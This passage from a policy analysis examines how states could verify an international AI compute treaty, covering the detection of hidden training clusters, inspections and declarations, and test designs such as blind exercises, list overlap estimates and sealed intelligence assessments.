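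Utilization changes these times only modestly. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on 10,000 H100-equivalents takes 5.3 years at 30% utilization and 3.2 years at 50%. Training in 16-bit numbers would double all the times in the table. The choice of limit matters far more than utilization. If other states need a year to find a cluster and respond, they have to be able to find clusters of 40,000 H100-equivalents under a 10<sup>27</sup> limit, but clusters of 40 under a 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Forty H100s fit in five servers, too few for satellites to help find, so the stricter treaty would have to depend on chip records and people.

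An intelligence service could therefore be able to verify one treaty but not another. Open-source analysts regularly find unhidden clusters of 40,000 H100-equivalents, and a state should do at least as well. That would justify reasonable confidence in a treaty with a 10<sup>27</sup> limit if hiding made no difference, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would finish a run at the limit in under five months.

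A cluster of that size might also take only months to set up. If a state matched the 122 days that xAI reported for its first Colossus cluster, it could go from an empty factory to a finished run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about nine months. The United States took about as long to get inspectors into the tunnels at Kumchang-ri after its suspicions became public.

These times will also shrink, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. According to the draft treaty's notes, the number needed has historically fallen about threefold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations today. On 10,000 H100-equivalents, the run would take four years if it began now, 16 months if it began in a year and a little over five months if it began in two. A cheater would do best to wait about 16 months and then train for 11, finishing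 in about 27 months instead of four years.

Progress can also come in jumps. The same notes cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by 7.2 times. Another jump of that size would shorten the four-year run to less than seven months, and other governments might not know about the change.

Treaty members could lower the limits as training becomes more efficient, but the limits would soon reach sizes that are hard to detect. A limit that started at 50,500 H100-equivalents and fell by a factor of three each year would reach 10,000 in about 18 months and 1,000 about two years later, so the draft treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead treats verification as temporary. It suggests that while only a few large clusters can reach the frontier, states study new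 AI capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

### Which inferences the civilian record supports

| Inference | Support from civilian finds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can find a large cluster that nobody is hiding | Strong | Epoch AI has located 99 sites, though often after a published lead |
| Outsiders can estimate the power of a site they know about | Fairly strong | Estimates mostly agree with permits and company figures |
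| Analysts can map what normal construction looks like | Good for the United States, weaker elsewhere | The record includes few Chinese sites |
| A state would catch a particular share of hidden clusters | None | No published search has had a known set of hidden clusters to find |
| Searchers would rarely accuse an innocent site | None | Analysts haven't published how often they wrongly flag ordinary buildings |
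| Searchers could find clusters below 10 MW | Very little | The one published test missed all four of its small sites |
| A country where analysts find nothing suspicious has nothing to hide | Very little | Analysts would probably miss most concealed clusters |

Civilian methods are most useful for checking sites that a state has already declared. A treaty would probably produce long lists of such sites, and analysts have shown that they can count cooling towers, date construction and tell which buildings are running. If a state declared 50 MW of chips at a site with enough cooling for 150 MW, an analyst could ask what the extra cooling was for. The draft treaty would also require owners to switch off chips that inspectors can't monitor reliably. Snow in the chillers' fans, which analysts saw at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, would be some evidence that the chips were off.

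A record of normal construction also gives searchers something to compare a suspicious building with, including roughly how long data centers take to build and how much cooling a building of a given size usually has. Searchers could use this to rule out many innocent sites, particularly in countries with good records. But a builder who wants a cluster to pass for an ordinary warehouse or cloud data center can study the same record and copy the features that analysts have learned to ignore.

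Civilian finds are relevant mainly to detecting undeclared clusters at separate sites, and even perfect detection of those would meet only part of a treaty's verification needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks: that states describe their declared computing work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that declared clusters do no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The last check covers hidden rooms inside known data centers as well as separate sites.

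A cheater who weighed the odds would target the weakest check, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance at that check. Excellent satellites might only push a rival to run forbidden work at a declared site. But, as the paper notes, a state could also cheat a little on several checks at once. The paper suggests leaving a margin by setting the limit for each check below the overall limit, perhaps at half.

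### How a treaty would change the search

The searches so far took place without any rules against hiding. Two 1972 agreements, SALT I on offensive missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, contained almost identical rules of this kind. Each side could use its own satellites and other technical means to check compliance, and neither could interfere with the other's or deliberately conceal things in a way that impeded them. The INF Treaty of 1987 had similar rules and went further for certain mobile missiles. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the missiles' garages and display the missiles for satellites to photograph. The Soviet Union had to do this within six hours of the request and leave everything in place until 12 hours after the request.

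The draft AI treaty borrows the bans on interference and concealment. Their main advantage is that they make hiding itself a violation, so an agency that finds a camouflaged cooling plant could object to the camouflage before it knows what is in the building.

But such bans have always had exceptions. SALT I and the ABM Treaty didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that the United States was covering its Minuteman missile silos with shelters during construction work. The United States said the shelters protected the work from the weather, and eventually cut their size by about half. Data center builders already do many things that make sites harder to identify, such as using shell companies and putting substations inside buildings, and a state could defend most of these as normal practice.

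The draft also defines national technical means broadly, to include cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites. It protects these means only when parties use them in line with international law, but leaves unclear whether a data center that encrypts its messages or removes a foreign intruder from its network would be interfering with them. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with the radio signals that missiles send during tests. SALT II, which never formally took effect, allowed each side to encrypt those signals except where encryption impeded verification.

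Declarations would help searchers more than the concealment ban would. Under the draft treaty, each party would have 120 days to gather all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register with the location, type and number of chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. After that, any cluster above that size missing from the register would be a violation, whatever its use. Searchers would no longer have to find out what the chips were training, which is the hardest thing to establish from outside.

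The timetable looks optimistic. In an appendix to the same document, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents are expected to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the rest are allowed two years, well beyond the 120 days in the treaty text. Civilian experience supports the first-day target, at least for unhidden sites. The later targets depend on sales records, interviews and police work inside each country. These are powerful against a company that fails to register its chips, but nearly useless if the government running the search is hiding them.

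Tracking new chips would make the search for hidden clusters easier every year. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, searchers would only need to find the chips that existed when the treaty began. The hidden stock couldn't grow, and it would become less useful as chips failed and newer ones outperformed them. This depends on monitoring every factory that makes AI chips, including China's. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now. A state could also stockpile chips during the negotiations. They think roughly one million chips might remain untraced. If those were H100s in a single cluster, the cluster could do 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about two weeks.

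Inspections would let searchers check the sites they suspect. Under the draft treaty, a state would have to open a suspect site within 24 hours of a formal demand. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it, which would make it harder to repeat Iraq's truck convoy. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country. If a search left 50 plausible sites, as in the earlier example, checking them all would take two and a half years.

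A bigger weakness is that inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. As written, the draft would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. The draft models its inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it within 12 hours. Even with that rule, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so an easy procedure doesn't guarantee that governments will use it.

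### Combining intelligence with inspections

The draft treaty and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* both rely on national intelligence agencies to find what a state hasn't declared, but they connect the agencies to the treaty differently. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would give both everything it received, including registers and inspection results. Other members could volunteer intelligence, and a credible tip could lead to an inspection. The draft wouldn't require any member to spy, because the drafters expect governments that fear superintelligence to do so anyway.

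*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification that reinforce each other, because avoiding one can expose a cheater to another. A state that builds underwater to escape satellites would need specialist contractors, whose staff could reveal the project. The paper doesn't propose giving an international body its own spies, because that would create a new espionage risk for member states. It notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

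It also covers what to do when the evidence is ambiguous, which would probably be the usual case. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, then run a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster, and eventually impose partial penalties. A refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of cheating, as it can in nuclear inspections.

These steps take time, and there might be little of it. Under the draft treaty, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a banned run before the explanation was due, so the process would mostly help against a cheater who needed many runs to get anything useful.

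### Proving a violation to others

An intelligence agency may be sure that a rival is cheating and still be unable to convince anyone else. Publishing an intercepted call will make the people on the line stop talking, and publishing a photograph from inside the rival's building could get the source arrested. But if the agency publishes nothing, other governments have to take its word.

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before accepting another state's intelligence. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs to the UN Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the council that activity in one pair of the images could just as easily have been routine. Blix could say this because he had inspectors in Iraq, while most of the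 governments in the room had no way to check Powell's evidence.

In February 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board American satellite photographs of Yongbyon, which indicated that North Korea had disguised a nuclear waste site. The photographs persuaded the board's member governments to demand a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

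Civilian evidence has the advantage that others can check it. Anyone who doubts a commercial image can buy another of the same place, perhaps from a different company. Publishing a commercial image also doesn't reveal how a government first learned of the site. An agency could find a building through an informant, then buy commercial images of it and show those. The IAEA's commercial images of Fordow worked somewhat like this, since they let outsiders confirm the timing of construction that American officials already knew about.

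However, images would prove less about an AI cluster than about a missile silo. A photograph of a warehouse with too many chillers shows only that it has a lot of cooling. To prove a violation, the accuser also has to show that the building contains AI chips above the limit and that the state left it off the register. An inspection could establish in an hour that the chips are there and exceed the limit.

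The second is a problem for civilians because the register might be secret. The draft treaty would have states send their registers to the technical body but doesn't require them to be published. In START I, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty, the corresponding exchange of site coordinates was classified. If AI registers were secret too, open-source analysts could find a cluster but not tell whether it was undeclared. Publishing the registers would fix this, though some governments would object to revealing military sites. The technical body could instead answer yes or no when someone asked whether a specific address was registered.

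Public evidence matters most to states without strong intelligence services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that other countries would find intelligence harder to verify than most other kinds of evidence. The draft treaty doesn't give smaller members the automatic access to information that the United States and China would have. If the United States accused China of hiding a cluster, Brazil or Kenya would depend on what the United States released, China's reply and commercial images. Civilian analysts couldn't find most hidden clusters, but they could help these governments judge whether an accusation was plausible.

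An international agency with its own satellites would let small states detect more. France proposed one at the United Nations in 1978, and a group of UN experts concluded in 1981 that it was feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed it, and nobody built it. Commercial satellite images have since made such monitoring much cheaper.

### Deterrence without inspections

Some proposals rely less on proving violations than on threatening to stop them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with espionage and covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Similarly, the draft treaty would let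 members seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort when they had credible evidence of a serious violation.

A state can't bomb a cluster it hasn't located, so civilian finds make the threat of bombing somewhat more credible for the largest sites operating today. Colossus 2 and Stargate, for example, are on public maps. But the threat gives governments a reason to put important clusters where rivals can't find them. The more seriously they take it, the less finds of unhidden sites show about whether a state could carry it out. A treaty register would give governments the same reason to hide clusters, since it would also serve as a list of targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* responds that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite this risk.

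A state could carry out some threats against a suspected cheater without locating its hidden cluster. A cyberattack needs access to the cluster's network, which an agency might gain through a supplier. The state could also punish the suspected cheater by attacking clusters it has already located. That might deter a government that depended on those clusters, but it wouldn't stop a hidden training run already under way.

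Using force in response to a false alarm would also be far more dangerous than making a false accusation under a treaty. The draft treaty would require a state that used force to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but not its evidence. The treaty's council would review the action, but possibly only after the strike, when the only proof that the target was an ordinary data center might be in the wreckage.

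## What test would measure what states could detect?

Measuring a detection rate requires a count or estimate of how many clusters there were to find, which past searches lacked. A test could use sites whose locations are known, have someone hide sites on purpose, estimate the total from the overlap between lists of sites, or record what agencies suspect and check it once the facts are known.

None of the AI treaty proposals described earlier reports a trial in which one team hid a cluster and another looked for it. Clymer's test of his data center classifier probably comes closest, but nobody was hiding the sites used in that test. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the verification methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. The work they want started early includes secure chip hardware and chip tracking, which fits their doubts about finding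 secret buildings. Nuclear inspectors have much more experience with staged exercises.

### Images without the leads

In a retrospective trial, an organizer gives analysts satellite images of the areas around data centers with known locations, but no press reports, permits or company statements. The images should start before the owner's announcement and continue through construction, so the organizer can score how early analysts recognize a site. Some areas should contain no data center but many similar buildings. Warehouses would be good decoys because they can be as large as data halls. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

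This trial would measure how much of the analysts' success remains without leads. If a second team had the same images plus permits, and a third had the images plus press reports, comparing the three teams' scores would show what each source adds. Those scores would be better evidence than the histories of individual finds.

A test can make analysts look more reliable than they are if data centers make up a larger share of its buildings than they do in a real region. Suppose analysts recognize 90% of data centers and wrongly flag 1% of other large buildings. In a trial with 100 of each, they would flag 91 buildings and be right about 90 of them. In a region with 20 data centers among 10,000 large buildings, they would flag about 118 and be right about only 18. The organizer should report both error rates and, if possible, have analysts search whole regions.

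Analysts may also remember the answers. Anyone who follows AI news would recognize Colossus 2, and an AI tool trained on web pages might have learned the coordinates of the best-known sites. Testing analysts on obscure sites would help, but any public list leaves out the sites that were hardest to find, as the record of known nuclear sites does. A cloud company could fix this by giving the test's organizer a complete private list of its data centers, including the small ones.

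Even then, the trial would use sites that nobody had disguised. It withholds the builder's disclosures but leaves the cooling towers in plain view, so its result would probably be an upper limit on what the same analysts could detect with the same images if a builder were hiding a site.

### Hiding sites on purpose

A blind exercise would directly measure how well searchers detect hidden clusters. A cooperating government or company would disguise real or mock sites, and a separate team would search without knowing where they were or how many there were. A mock site could produce the heat of a real cluster without AI chips by using load banks, the large electric heaters that engineers use to test data centers before the servers arrive.

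A good result is stronger evidence when the test includes more sites. If the true detection rate is p, and the searchers find each site independently, the chance that they find all n sites is p<sup>n</sup>. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 80% takes 14 sites, the smallest n for which 0.8<sup>n</sup> is below 0.05. The table gives the number of sites needed for higher rates, and for searchers who miss one or two sites.

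| Detection rate to show | Sites needed if searchers miss none | If they miss one | If they miss two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

Good searchers could fail the smallest versions of these tests. A team with a true detection rate of 95% would find all 14 sites only 49% of the time. The organizer should therefore use more sites and decide beforehand how many misses to allow, since adding sites after each miss until the team passes would make the result meaningless. A small exercise can also only roughly estimate a middling rate. If searchers found 22 of 29 sites, or 76%, the true rate could be from a little under 60% to almost 90%.

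Measuring false alarms takes even more sites, though ordinary buildings cost nothing to include. To show that searchers wrongly flag fewer than 1% of them, the organizer would need to test the searchers on 299 such buildings with no false alarms.

Running 10 MW of heaters at a hidden site for a month would use about $580,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $34 million for 59 sites. An organizer might save money by disguising many sites the same way, but then the sites would no longer be independent. Searchers who saw through one disguise would probably see through all of them, so 59 sites might provide little more evidence than one.

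### The search in Jordan

The closest precedent for a blind search is a 2014 exercise in Jordan by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing to verify a ban on nuclear tests that has not yet entered into force. Mackby (2015) describes it in detail in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* A fictional country called Alluvia accused its neighbor, Maridia, of testing a bomb underground, based on a magnitude 4 seismic event and traces of radioactive xenon. Forty inspectors had 30 days to search about 1,000 square kilometers.

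Only the control team knew the scenario. Its designers had set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, and they added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analyzed them. The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest from the ground and the air, and within days they were concentrating on two. One had a locked door in a hillside that might have led to a tunnel, and the other was an old quarry with cracked buildings and wires coming out of a pipe.

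The people playing Maridia resisted much as a real government might. They blamed an earthquake and a medical isotope plant, declared the quarry off-limits for security reasons, and delayed the arrival of machines for sampling gas from the soil. The inspectors eventually found xenon and argon at the quarry that experts considered a sign of a nuclear explosion.

In the exercise described in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), inspectors had one staged explosion site to find. By the formula above, finding one site out of one shows only that the detection rate is above 5%. That doesn't support the claim by the organization's head, quoted in the same article, that it is "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us".

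The scenario also favored the searchers. Labak, Sussman and colleagues explain in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (2016) that its designers built features that the inspectors could detect with the techniques the treaty allows, including buried pipes and borehole casings. That was sensible because the organization wanted to practice those techniques, but a real cheater would choose features that the techniques would miss. The inspectors also knew roughly where to look from the seismic signal. Inner Mongolia is about 1,200 times larger than their search area, and an AI cluster produces no such signal when it starts up.

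The exercise was most useful for exposing practical failures. Mackby reports that experts thought some inspectors had missed obvious signs, that the team took too few samples, and that a camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned. An exercise on AI clusters would probably reveal similar problems, such as analysts overlooking images they already have.

The organization scheduled another exercise in Namibia for October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that by October 16 the inspectors had started searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. Robert Floyd, who now heads the organization, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that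 international experts had written the scenario and placed the evidence. The organization planned to spend about a year evaluating the Jordan exercise, so a full evaluation of this one may not appear until late 2027.

### Confidence is not detection

Britain and Norway tested a different part of verification, whether inspectors could follow a nuclear warhead through dismantlement without learning its secrets. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes their June 2009 exercise, in which the countries swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played the inspecting country, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. A jointly built detector showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material and a red light if it didn't.

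The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared object had moved through the whole process. The green light showed that the material was there, but none of their measurements could confirm that the object had been a warhead. They could check only what Torland had declared. Inspecting a declared data center has the same limit, since counting the chips at a registered site would show whether the register was right about that site but not whether there were chips elsewhere.

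Both teams were confident despite the weaknesses they saw. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts. The report identifies several points at which the host might have diverted material but describes no actual attempt to cheat, so the exercise couldn't show how often the inspectors would have caught one. The two sides also grew friendlier during the work, which the report describes as useful for building trust but something to manage.

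Britain and Norway held a follow-on exercise in 2010 (UKNI 2012). In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain ran a similar exercise between two fictional nuclear powers, described in Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes from the U.S.-U.K. exercise that confidence in the process could be easily disrupted. If inspectors can be confident despite weak seals and easily lose confidence in other circumstances, their confidence is a poor measure of what they can detect. An AI exercise should instead count what the searchers find and what they miss.

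### Why volunteers may hide badly

A company that agreed to disguise data centers for an exercise would still have to follow building codes and file permits. It couldn't jail employees who talked, order the local utility to keep quiet or spend five years preparing. A government could do more, but it wouldn't want to show foreign searchers its best concealment methods. Scher and Thiergart assume that whoever cheats on an AI treaty would be a well-resourced state, the opponent that volunteers are least able to imitate.

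This could badly distort the result. In the earlier invented example, a state found 93% of careless hiders and 42% of careful ones. If all 14 volunteers in an exercise were careless, the state would have a 36% chance of finding them all. The organizer would then announce a detection rate above 80%, which would be true of the volunteers but about double the rate for careful hiders.

The searchers would hold back too. An intelligence agency is unlikely to bribe a volunteer's employees or break into its network, and it wouldn't want outsiders to see how it does so. An exercise without those methods would mostly test satellites and public records, and might understate what the agency could do. The organizer could give the searchers invented tips, but the result would then depend on how many tips the organizer thought realistic.

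Paying the hiding team for every site that stays hidden would reduce the first problem, especially if former intelligence officers planned the disguises. The second problem has no such simple fix. An agency could run its own secret exercise with its full methods, but other governments would have to trust the score it reported.

### Estimating the total from two lists

The third test requires no staged sites. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. Two groups of searchers could do the same with data centers by compiling separate lists and comparing them. If the lists have n₁ and n₂ sites, and m sites appear on both, the estimated total is

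N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one group lists 90 sites, the other lists 60, and 50 sites are on both lists. The first group found 50 of the second group's 60 sites, or 83%. If it found the same share of all sites, its 90 sites are 83% of the total, which is 108. The lists name 100 different sites between them, so about eight are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the total could be between about 100 and 116.

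That narrow range is valid only if the groups searched independently, and they probably wouldn't have. Existing public lists are poor candidates because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, Data Center Map, Baxtel and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's atlas all draw on permits, news articles and other open sources. Groups that use the same sources tend to find the same sites, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

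The same lists could fit a much larger total. Suppose 45 of the 50 shared sites are on both lists only because the press reported them. Without those, the first list has 45 sites, the second has 15, and they share five. The formula then gives 135 sites that the press never mentioned, and adding back the 45 brings the total to 180. About 80 sites would be missing from both lists instead of eight.

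Removing the press-reported sites and estimating the rest separately, as in this example, corrects that error if the researchers know where each entry came from. Site size causes a similar error because both groups find the large sites and miss the small ones. Separate estimates for large and small sites can reduce this error, but the two groups may have too few small sites in common to give a useful estimate.

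Other errors make the estimate too high. If one group concentrated on the United States and the other on China, their lists would share few sites. Careless matching also lowers the count of shared sites. If five of the 50 shared sites appeared under different names, such as a parent company on one list and a shell company on the other, the researchers would count only 45 matches and estimate 120.

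No adjustment can reveal sites that neither group could see. If a country had 40 clusters in the back rooms of ordinary data centers, and both groups worked only from satellite images, their lists would be the same as if those clusters didn't exist, and the formula would still give 108. The formula estimates how many sites can be found with these methods. That is useful for checking how complete a public database is, but it could be falsely reassuring about a treaty violator.

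An agency could get a better estimate by comparing a list of clusters found in satellite images with one from informants or purchase records, since either list might include clusters the other misses. Carefully hidden clusters would still tend to be missing from both.

### Sealed assessments

An agency could also record its suspicions before anyone knows whether they are right. Each entry would give a location to within perhaps a kilometer, an estimated size, the date and the probability that the site is an AI cluster. The agency would give the file to a trusted body, such as a parliamentary auditor, or publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. It should add random text to the file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could hash likely lists of locations and see which one matched.

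Reviewers would later open the file and compare it with open-source findings, inspection results or declassified records to see whether the agency had known about sites before civilians did. A sealed list from early 2021 would have shown whether American intelligence already knew about China's missile silos when analysts reported them. Reviewers could also check the agency's probabilities, since about 80% of the sites it rated 80% likely to be clusters should turn out to be clusters.

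Suppose an agency seals a list of 40 suspected sites, and over the following year open-source analysts find 20 new ones, of which 15 are on the list. The agency already knew about 75% of the sites the analysts found. The other 25 entries on its list might be clusters that analysts missed or ordinary warehouses, and nobody can tell which without inspecting them. The test therefore mainly measures how well the agency detects sites that civilians can also find. Those sites are easier to detect, so 75% probably overstates the share of deliberately hidden clusters that the agency would find.

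An agency could also manipulate its score. If it chose which files to open, it could open only its successes. It could list thousands of buildings to be sure of including the right ones, or write entries too vague to be wrong. To prevent this, the reviewers would need to know how many files exist, open all of them on a fixed schedule, and count wrong entries against the agency.

Declassified records have similar gaps, because governments decide what to release and often wait decades. In the United States, automatic declassification usually happens after 25 years, with many exceptions. Records that old could show how well agencies found hidden sites with the satellites and informants of the time, but a treaty signed now would depend on how well they can find them with today's. Scoring sealed files after two or three years would be more useful, if agencies accepted the risk that an early release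 could expose a source or warn a builder to move the chips.
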